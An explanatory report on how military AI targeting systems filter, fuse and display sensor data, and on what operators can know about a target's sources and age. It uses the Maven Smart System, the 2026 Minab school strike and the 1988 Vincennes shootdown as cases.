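# What operators of military AI targeting systems are told about the data behind a target

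## How sensor data becomes a target on an operator's screen

Military AI targeting systems gather data from sensors and intelligence sources, search it for objects or people that a force might attack, and show proposed targets to an operator. An operator is anyone who uses the system's output to propose, check or approve a target, including analysts, targeting officers, weapon crews and commanders. Before anything appears on the operator's screen, software sorts and merges the data and leaves most of it out. All the work between collection and display is called pre-processing.

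Armed forces stress that a person still decides. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University quotes the post at the start of a study of these tools. Even if Cooper is right, his statement does not settle what an operator needs to know about the data behind a proposed target, and about what software did to that data, in order to judge the proposal. It also does not settle whether an operator who lacks this knowledge has any real power over the strike or only the formal right to approve or reject it.

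### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares what happens when each mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks unless something stops it, whereas the decision-support system's error harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

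The same system can either leave it to a person to engage a target or engage the target itself. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode.

Decision support is older than AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They sort newer systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or prescribe an action, and note that many do more than one of these. The opening observations of the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) contrast a descriptive output, which classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, with a prescriptive one, which gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and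 recommends long-range artillery.

Getting from the first of those outputs to the last requires judging that the vehicle is hostile, that it is dangerous, and that artillery is the right response. People used to make these judgements one at a time. The ICRC warns that when software combines them into one output, the operator may only have to judge whether to rely on the system.

### What goes in

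The systems use several kinds of data, which can be wrong in different ways. Satellites take ordinary photographs, which need daylight and clear skies. They also take radar images, which need neither but show how strongly a surface reflects radio waves. Drones send video of a small area for hours. Ground and airborne radars measure position and movement. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, including phone location. It can locate a phone, but someone has to infer who is carrying it. Human reports depend on what a witness saw and how long ago.

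Standing databases hold target records, which state what a place or person is and why a force may attack it. Unlike a photograph, which shows a place at one moment, a target record stays in force until somebody changes it.

### One truck, from detection to display

Suppose a satellite photographs a valley where an enemy is hiding mobile missile launchers, and the picture shows a long truck beside a road. The numbers that follow are invented, and real systems differ and often combine steps. An archive may keep everything, but only what each step passes to the next matters to the operator.

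In the first step, detection, computer-vision software scans the image and draws a box around each shape that resembles the objects in its training data, with a score from 0 to 1. Whoever configured the software has set a threshold, the score above which it reports a detection. If the threshold is 0.5 and a truck scores 0.71, the software passes on a box with coordinates, a time and the score. It does not pass on the rest of the image, including any shapes that scored below 0.5. If five similar trucks are parked in a haulage yard 200 metres away, each half under a roof and so scoring below the threshold, the list of detections will not include them.

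A drone now takes over, and the truck drives off. From here the software keeps a track, a running estimate of the truck's position, movement and identity that it updates with each new detection. The arithmetic is worth a look, because information disappears in it without anyone having chosen to remove it. Say the track predicts that the truck is 100 metres past a bridge, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 20 metres. The new detection puts it at 130 metres, with a typical error of 10. A Kalman filter, the standard method, weights the two by their variances, which are the squares of those errors:

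- weight on the new detection = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8
- new position = 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124 metres
- new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80, a typical error of about 9 metres

If the prediction and the detection had both been 124 metres, the filter would still have given an estimate of 124 metres, with the same typical error of about 9 metres. The track keeps the estimate but not the measurements, so it doesn't show that the original prediction and detection disagreed by 30 metres. Some trackers monitor such disagreements and increase the error accordingly, but the basic filter does not.

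All of this assumes that the software has matched the new detection to the right truck. If the truck passes under a flyover and two trucks come out, the software compares each with the position and speed that the track predicts, and perhaps with the first truck's appearance, then adds the better fit to the track. If one truck is 10 metres from the predicted spot and the other 14, and the typical error is 20, the two are almost equally likely to be the right one. Some software keeps both possibilities for a while before dropping one. Either way, the map ends up showing an unbroken line, without the other candidate. A wrong match also gives the wrong truck the first truck's history, so if the first truck left a military depot that morning, the track will show the wrong truck leaving it.

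Classification gives the truck a label from a fixed list. If the model's scores are 0.55 for a missile launcher, 0.35 for a fuel tanker and 0.10 for anything else, the label is "missile launcher", and the tanker's score may not be passed on. The model cannot output a label that is not on the list. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tests models on classes such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account from about 2023 by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer there.

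A short list of object categories can leave out important distinctions. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an early example from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to bring AI into targeting. The project had aimed to distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft found subclasses too hard to identify and cut the list to people and vehicles. An object sometimes covered only three pixels. Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. A model that outputs only "person" does not distinguish combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Manson adds that the algorithms have since improved.

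So far, the truck's identification rests on imagery alone. Fusion combines the imagery with other data: a radar return from the same road, an intercept that places a phone associated with a missile unit within 400 metres, an informant's report from last week of launchers in the valley, and a database entry for a garrison 12 kilometres away. None of these items identifies this truck. Fusion produces one object with one location, one identity, and perhaps one confidence score, the system's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. The fused data includes the 400-metre figure and the age of the informant's report only if the designers preserved provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from, when, and what was done to it.

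Before the US military had such software, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says 97 percent of the time went on gathering the data. A useful side effect of gathering it by hand was that an analyst who fetched a fact knew which terminal it came from.

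Ranking puts the truck in a queue with other detections. Chabrier-Montijo writes that staff at XVIII Airborne Corps judge detections against three documents the commander has already approved. One lists the most important target types, one sets the standards a detection must meet to count as a target, and one specifies how to attack each type. Such standards commonly limit the age of the information and the error in the location, so staff can apply them only if both figures are still attached to the detection. The queue shows the order of the detections but not the size of the gaps between them, so an operator can't tell from it whether the first ranked far above the second or only just above it. People may never look at detections that rank low. Blanchard and Bruun also write that prioritising software influences which potential targets people see.

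The last step is display. Manson compares the map in the American system to Google Earth, with white dots that carry a coordinate, an elevation and a marking as friend or foe. CSIS reports that a potential target in live video appears inside a yellow box. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that the software can also restrict the data and change what the screen shows according to the user's role or security clearance. There are good reasons for this, such as sharing a map with allies without sharing all the secret information behind it, but it means that two people discussing the same dot may have different facts in front of them.

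### The people along the way

The people who handle a proposed target have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In Chabrier-Montijo's account, the detections from a satellite pass appear on the whole staff's screens at once, and imagery analysts see the same layer as the field artillery intelligence officer, who links intelligence to the guns. Analysts accept or reject each detection, and developers use those decisions to improve the model. The staff then carry out target vetting, a review of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, and send the targets that pass to a digital workbench for prioritising. The targets then go to the artillery's fire-control network or out over a data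 link as tracks.

An imagery analyst is closest to the evidence and can compare the detection box with the pixels inside it. A targeting officer works with the detection and the commander's priorities. A lawyer or commander usually sees the truck later, as a nomination with a label and supporting material that others have chosen, although a commander on the same platform can in principle open the image too. The crew that fires the weapon needs little more than a location and a description. The Department of War reports that in a recent exercise, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while the unit received targeting data through the Maven system. A crew in that position has no independent view of the target. Along much of this chain, people have more formal authority but less contact with the original data, so the process works only if those further along can trust or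 check what the people before them did.

### The Maven Smart System

The main real example of such a chain comes from Project Maven, a US team that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in April 2017 with Cukor in charge. Its first job was to analyze drone video from the Middle East, which people had previously gone through by eye. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that this footage came to more than 4 million hours by 2019. Google supplied early technology and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner.

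"Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes AI models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which people use the models' output. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. Other firms, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, make much of the AI that feeds it, and Probasco counts at least 21 private companies involved in its development. An operator who wants to know how a particular detection came about may therefore be using one company's software to ask about another company's model, which ran on data that neither company owns.

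The platform combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. CSIS puts the number at 179 for Central Command in 2024 and reports that it has since grown. The platform also offers language models for querying and summarising. In one interface, a user can select a detection, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that this used to take eight or nine systems.

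Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Errors in those inputs can therefore enter Maven. US missiles destroyed a school at Minab in Iran in February 2026, for example, after it had entered the system under an old military classification. Palantir told the newspaper that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. That leaves checking the inputs to the agencies that supply them and to the operators, who see the inputs only after Maven has combined them.

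The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to officials cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves. Stanley credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers is about speed and manpower. In exercises, XVIII Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the pace of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which drew on more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets staff choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split the work evenly and one person looks at each target, they have 72 seconds for each decision.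 Whether that is enough time depends heavily on what the screen shows them.

### Facts about the data, facts about the processing, and explanations

An operator who has 72 seconds to assess a truck boxed on the screen could use three kinds of information. Facts about the data include which sensor took the picture, when, at what resolution, and when somebody last checked the database entry. Facts about the processing include where the threshold was, how close the match under the flyover was, and which sources went into the fused identity. An explanation of the model's output covers why the model scored "missile launcher" higher than "fuel tanker", and might highlight the part of the image that most affected the score.

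Data transparency means access to the facts about the data and how it was processed. It is easy to confuse with explanation because people use "transparency" for both. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records an expert panel in The Hague at which Jurriaan van Diggelen argued that users who cannot explain how a system reached its decision may follow it blindly. He added that explanations have to be brief because an operator may have no time to consider a long one.

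He is right about blind following, but explanations alone will not prevent it. An explanation covers how the model got from the image to the label. If the image is nine days old, even a perfect explanation of why the model labelled an object a launcher shows only where a launcher was nine days ago. An operator who knows the date, the sensor and the threshold, but has no explanation, still cannot tell why the model chose "launcher" over "tanker".

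Some facts about the data are also easier to show than an explanation of the model's output. A collection date takes up a few characters, while explaining the output of a large neural network is still a research problem. But the full provenance of 150 inputs would overwhelm any operator, so someone has to choose which facts to show.

Neither kind of information settles whether an attack is lawful. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the same panel that a system that detects the shape of a tank has made no legal judgement about attacking it, since that depends on the circumstances, including which civilians are nearby. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge outputs, and to check them against another source of information. To make that check, an operator needs to know which sources the system has already used in its processing.

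## Origin and age: where a target record came from and when it was last checked

Before checking a proposed target against a second source, an operator needs to know where the first source came from and how old it is. Its age is the time since a sensor or witness last observed what it describes. But a screen could show any of several dates, and these can be years apart.

The collection time is when the sensor took the picture or the witness saw the place. The review time is when a person last examined the record and confirmed or changed it. The display time is when the software last refreshed the screen. A review makes the evidence newer only if the reviewer looks at more recent material. Suppose a satellite photographed a warehouse in 2018, an analyst reviewed the record in 2024 using the same photograph, and an operator opens the record in 2026. The display time is 2026 and the review is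 two years old, but the evidence about the warehouse is eight years old.

### How age builds up

If a source makes a new observation at a fixed interval T, and each observation takes time d to reach the screen, then an observation is d old when it appears and d + T old when the next one replaces it. Whenever the operator looks, the information is therefore between d and d + T old, and on average it is d + T/2 old.

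Suppose drone video refreshes every 10 seconds with a delay of 2 seconds, while satellite images come once a day and take 6 hours to process and deliver:

- drone video: between 2 and 12 seconds old
- satellite image: between 6 and 30 hours old, and 18 hours on average

If the system nominates a target only when both sources support it, the satellite data behind a nomination can be up to 30 hours old, and a quarter of the time it will be more than a day old. The screen still looks live because the drone video keeps moving. A faster drone feed wouldn't make the satellite data any newer. Cutting the satellite's delay from 6 hours to 3 would lower the maximum age to 27 hours, while adding a second daily pass instead would lower it to 18.

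How much the 30 hours matter depends on which source supplies which fact. If the satellite image only confirms that a bridge exists, they hardly matter. But if the image showed that a long vehicle was a missile launcher, and the drone shows only a long vehicle in the same place, the identification is 30 hours old. The launcher may have left since then, and a fuel tanker may have parked there.

### What corroboration costs in time

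Research on the age of information has mostly treated sources as interchangeable, so only the freshest one matters and adding sensors makes the data fresher. *Decision Age* (Monzon Baeza, 2026) instead considers rules that require corroboration, which have to wait for the slowest source they need. Each combination of sources that would satisfy the rule is as old as its oldest item, and the "decision age" is the age of the youngest such combination. If the rule needs any k sources out of n, the decision age is the age of the k-th freshest source.

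When all n sources share the same interval and delay but their timing is unrelated, the average has a simple form:

- average decision age = d + T × k / (n + 1)

The reason is that n dots dropped at random on a line cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the k-th dot is on average k pieces from the start. Suppose six satellites each pass once a day with a 6-hour delay. The evidence is on average about 9 hours old if the rule requires an image from any one of them, and nearly 27 hours old if it requires images from all six.

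If delays are ignored, a rule that requires all of eight scheduled sources makes the evidence 1.78 times as old, on average, as it would be with a single source. For eight sources that report at random moments, the ratio is 2.72, and it rises without limit as more sources are added.

Monzon Baeza then simulates the surveillance of a port approach with six sensors: a radar, ships' identification transponders, an ordinary camera, an infrared camera, a drone and an underwater listening array. They report at intervals from 1.5 to 10 seconds. A boat at about 30 knots covers 100 metres in 6.49 seconds, so the simulation uses that as the critical age, after which evidence is too old to act on. The average decision age is 0.75 seconds if any one sensor can raise the alarm and 7.10 seconds if all six must agree. Rules that need up to four sensors always meet the limit, but a rule that needs five exceeds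 it 14% of the time, and one that needs all six exceeds it 62% of the time.

Under the five-sensor rule, gaps between observations account for 45% of the decision age, the corroboration requirement for 42%, and the communication network for only 13%, so a faster network would do little. The two cameras together set the decision age in 2.1% of cases, so improving them would have almost no effect. But losing the ordinary camera raises the failure rate from 14% to 62%, because the rule then requires all five remaining sensors, including the slowest.

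None of these figures comes from an operational system, and the formulas assume that the sources' ages are independent, which is false when sensors share a congested link. The figures show that a stricter corroboration rule reduces false alarms but results in older evidence. This is not an argument against corroboration, which exists to prevent false alarms. Engineers choose the rule with false alarms in mind, not time, Monzon Baeza observes, and they record their choice in a configuration file, which an operator is unlikely to read.

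The paper proposes that each observation carry the time when the sensor took the measurement, because a timestamp from when software finished processing makes data look fresher than it is. It also proposes that the display show the decision age divided by the critical age, so that any value above one means the data is out of date. Without some indication of age, a track symbol two seconds old looks the same as one four minutes old.

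That ratio suits a boat, whose speed determines how long a sighting stays useful. For a building, somebody would have to decide how long it can go without a check on what it is used for. A worse problem is that the upper limit of d + T on a target record's age holds only if another observation is scheduled. Otherwise, the record keeps ageing until someone decides to look.

### The databases behind American targets

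The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for the main American database of target records, the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on analysts entering data by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. It is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places forces must not attack. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source.

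Its intended replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which adds AI and more automation. Both systems now run side by side, and the full changeover is years behind schedule.

People inside the system knew how old the records were. Former intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts spent more than a year updating several thousand outdated targets there with new satellite imagery and other intelligence. Before the war with Iran, analysts again had thousands of targets to update and did not finish in time.

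### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces were attacking a neighbouring naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. One father told reporters that parents had been called to collect pupils, and that he was waiting at the front door for his two young children when the missile struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

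Counts of the dead differ, with the number of children ranging from 120 to 168. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg's investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times, reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Other reports fall between these figures. Michigan Public (2026), for example, reported "at least 165 civilians" dead.

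Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Several newspapers carried Bloomberg's stories and many outlets summarised CNN's, so there are fewer sources than reports. The evidence about the site is stronger, because anyone can buy the satellite images.

The Pentagon has kept its own findings secret. Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that an officer from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, led the investigation and submitted a report in April. In October unnamed sources said officials meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor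 (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had yet to release the findings. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing" in October, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

### A building that changed and a record that did not

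The school building once stood inside the naval compound, and satellite images from 2013 show a single site. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017 and describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had an official website, and Reuters (2026) cites archived copies of it.

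At least one American analyst noticed the changes, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to Bloomberg. In 2019 the analyst, who was studying possible targets in Iran, entered remarks about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remarks never reached commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst who thought the building looked like a school told one other person. In the years after 2019 the building came up for review several more times, but nobody updated the database.

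This was a failure of provenance because the correction existed inside US intelligence but was not attached to the record it corrected. Someone looking at the record would have had to know that another tool existed and might hold a remark about this building. At least two tools for remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database. In July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a potential target, and what happens to the target after they report one.

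Published figures for the age of the data differ. CNN's sources said the information on many targets, including this compound, was more than ten years old. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date it to about 2019. If both are right, the imagery was newer than the label that classed the building as a military facility. An image from 2019 should show the fence and the separate entrance, and perhaps the painted playground. Newer imagery would not have been enough, because somebody also had to compare it with the label and correct the record.

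Because the building had been reviewed repeatedly, an operator who saw only the date of the last review might have thought the record had been recently confirmed. The useful date was when the evidence for the words "naval facility" was collected.

### The checks that might have caught it

During target vetting, officials review disagreements about what a target is, along with any new imagery of it, so this is when somebody should compare the imagery with the target's label. Joint US doctrine calls vetting an "optional process" that the commander may order once staff have put together a target list. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before the war, but that the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the vetting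 procedures. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone vetted the Minab record properly and, if they did, what imagery they had.

Reviewers also check fixed targets in the last day or two before a strike, according to military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for computer-vision software to compare older and newer images of the site. A weakness of this process is that reviewers must spot an anomaly before they request the comparison that is best at finding anomalies. It is unclear whether anyone requested one before the school strike. Albergotti writes that without comparing old and new photographs, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

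Another possible check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that no such specialist reviewed the site, which they blamed on the cuts and on a decision not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error. UN investigators have since concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

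### Warnings that commanders bypassed

Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026 that the databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

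Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a longer summary of CNN's report, adds that both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating before use, and that a target could go onto a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. This claim rests on three anonymous sources. Centcom declined to comment, and a White House official said that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

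The same sources said analysts first updated records of mobile targets and of whatever seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile sites and aircraft. They updated fixed sites last because those do not move. This order is sensible for keeping locations current, since a launcher's position can be out of date within the hour while a building's stays correct for decades. But it does not account for changes in a building's use, such as the one at Minab, and a building's use determines whether a force may attack it.

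A commander can also learn only a limited amount from a warning that a record is old: the record may be wrong, but the warning doesn't identify the error. Many of the targets had information more than ten years old, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If most of the older records carried the same warning, it could not have singled out the school. A commander who took it seriously would have had to delay a large part of the attack or drop those targets. The remark from 2019 would have singled out the school, but it was in the unconnected tool.

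None of this excuses going ahead with the strike. When hundreds of records carry a warning, commanders have reason to check them all or to strike fewer targets. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders in the Minab strike knew the data was old and did not know the one fact that mattered about this target, which makes it harder to say how much control they had.

### What staff expected Maven to do

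The Minab record, with its old classification, went into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some of these staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why they expected that.

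Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Operators work from that understanding and have probably never seen the contract.

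An operator who wrongly believes that the software checks every record for age may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record is current. Without such a check, the absence of a warning carries no information, but the screen looks the same as it would if the record had passed. It is unclear whether the warnings in MIDB and MARS carried over into Maven. If they did not, CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are easy to reconcile, because senior officers could have bypassed a warning in one system while staff using another took the lack of a warning as a good sign.

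### Human error or reliance on AI

Albergotti's article, published on 18 March, argued that people were at fault for the strike, though many critics had blamed AI in the first weeks after it. The article's sources were former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. The compound had probably been on a target list that the US military had built up over decades, whereas AI at present mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite imagery, and they either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

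The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, and they described a combination of failures: outdated intelligence, compressed planning, cuts to civilian protection staff and too much reliance on AI. They spoke months later and knew what investigators had found, so their account deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom. But they are also anonymous and may have reasons to spread the blame.

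The two accounts conflict less than the headlines do. In both, people, not an AI model, gave the building its wrong label years earlier, and other people failed to correct it. Bloomberg's officials also offer an explanation of why nobody caught the mistake in February 2026. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Staff had spent part of those hours handling the evidence, which gave them some chance to notice a playground.

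Albergotti may well be right that AI could have prevented the strike, but his claim applies to software that someone has set up to compare images or search for schools. Centcom staff seem to have assumed that they had software like this. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. The Minab case fits that description well, because the software moved an old false assumption through the process faster.

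### Checks added after the strike

One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said this work had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has also begun an effort to use AI agents for such checks. One idea among targeting experts is to compare target records automatically with public sites such as Google Maps.

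A comparison with public maps might well have revealed the school in Minab, which operated openly. It would be less effective where public maps are poor or a building's use has changed recently. It could also mislead operators into assuming that unflagged data is sound. Before the strike, some staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for stale data. Maven now checks for some data problems, so an operator who sees no flag needs to know which problems it checked for and which sources it compared.

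Sharing the lessons of the strike has gone less well. After a noteworthy strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence as the third stage of a damage assessment. Cohen's sources said this review had not begun by early July, but a US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although the contents could have helped commanders still ordering strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes.

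## Measured and inferred: conclusions that a screen presents as observations

The military classification in the Minab record was a conclusion that somebody had drawn years earlier, but the database stored it as a fact. The same thing can happen within seconds on a radar screen. The screen shows both sensor measurements and conclusions that software or a crew member drew from measurements, usually with the same kind of symbol or number.

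Air-defence accidents are useful for studying the difference between measurement and inference because official inquiries could sometimes compare recorded data with what the crew believed. The systems in these accidents predate current AI and followed rules written by engineers, whereas newer targeting software often relies on models trained on examples. But the older systems also turned sensor data into a labelled object and left a person very little time to accept or reject it.

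### From an echo to an intention

A radar measures how long an echo takes to return, which gives the range, and the direction it comes from, which gives the bearing and the angle above the horizon. Software calculates almost everything else. It combines these measurements with the radar's location and the direction of north to place an aircraft on a map, and it compares successive positions to get a heading and a speed.

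Identifying an aircraft usually depends on separate equipment called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends out a radio query and listens for a coded reply. The reply is a measurement, but matching it to a particular aircraft is an inference, and so is the belief that only a certain type of aircraft uses that code. A label such as "hostile" adds a judgement about the pilot's intent, which no sensor measures.

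Even a heading can be less certain than it looks. Suppose a radar fixes an aircraft's position every 4 seconds, with a typical sideways error of 100 metres each time, and the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second:

- distance flown between fixes = 200 × 4 = 800 metres
- typical sideways error in the difference between two fixes = √(100² + 100²) = 141 metres
- typical error in heading = arctan(141 / 800) = 10 degrees

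Tracking software reduces this error by averaging over many fixes, but averaging makes it slow to show a turn. With or without averaging, the screen draws the heading as one sharp line.

The distinction is a matter of degree, since even a range reading goes through some processing. A practical test is to ask what else has to be true for an item to be right. A range needs little more than a working radar. The label "enemy fighter" needs the software to have matched the right reply to the right aircraft, the code to mean what the crew thinks it means, and nobody friendly to be using it. If the label looks as certain as the range, an operator with 30 seconds to spare has no reason to check the label first. A confidence score beside the label wouldn't show which of these assumptions is weak.

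### Iran Air 655 and USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, links a powerful radar to computers that track many objects at once. Aegis recorded its own data, so Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, could compare that data with what the crew remembered.

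The sensor data was good. The radar picked up the aircraft at 47 nautical miles and 900 feet and followed it as it climbed to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it about seven minutes later. The aircraft did not descend at any point before the missiles hit. The only IFF reply that Aegis attached to it was a code in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

Many of the crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The first step towards that belief was standing guidance that required US ships in the area to label every track coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner got that label as it crossed the coast. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, later ordered the guidance corrected.

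In the second step, the crew matched a real radio signal to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on the screen as it took off and queried its IFF. The zone from which that console picked up replies did not move with the selected aircraft. The supervisor did not reset it for almost 90 seconds, during which the airliner's symbol moved out to sea and the zone stayed near the airfield, which military aircraft also used. A reply then appeared in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

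The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screens. The tag did not show that the identification depended on a momentary reply, or that Aegis, which automatically matches replies to tracks, had no Mode II reply for this aircraft.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. About a minute later, the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the ships' shared data link as 4131. Aegis correctly identified both numbers as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474. Some three minutes after that, the British ship HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft as 4474, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the captain of Vincennes, William Rogers, asked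 for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft but not of the airliner.

A track number represents the software's current conclusion about which detections belong together. A crew naturally treats the number as a name, but the software can revise its conclusion and reuse the number without anyone on the ship noticing.

Fogarty did not give this explanation. He found that no two tracks had shared the number 4131 and concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred. He pointed instead to stress, which may have led an operator who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 to unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. He also raised the possibility that the operator had read out the falling range as if it were the altitude.

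But a finding about 4131 does not rule out a mistake about 4474. Fogarty's timeline shows that somebody on Vincennes selected the new 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the system showed its speed as 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although its recorded speed never passed 385. This is good evidence that someone read the wrong track. That mistake explains less well why one operator kept reporting a falling altitude mile after mile, since a five-second look gives only one or two readings. The ship did not record the internal voice circuit that carried these reports, so the question will probably stay open.

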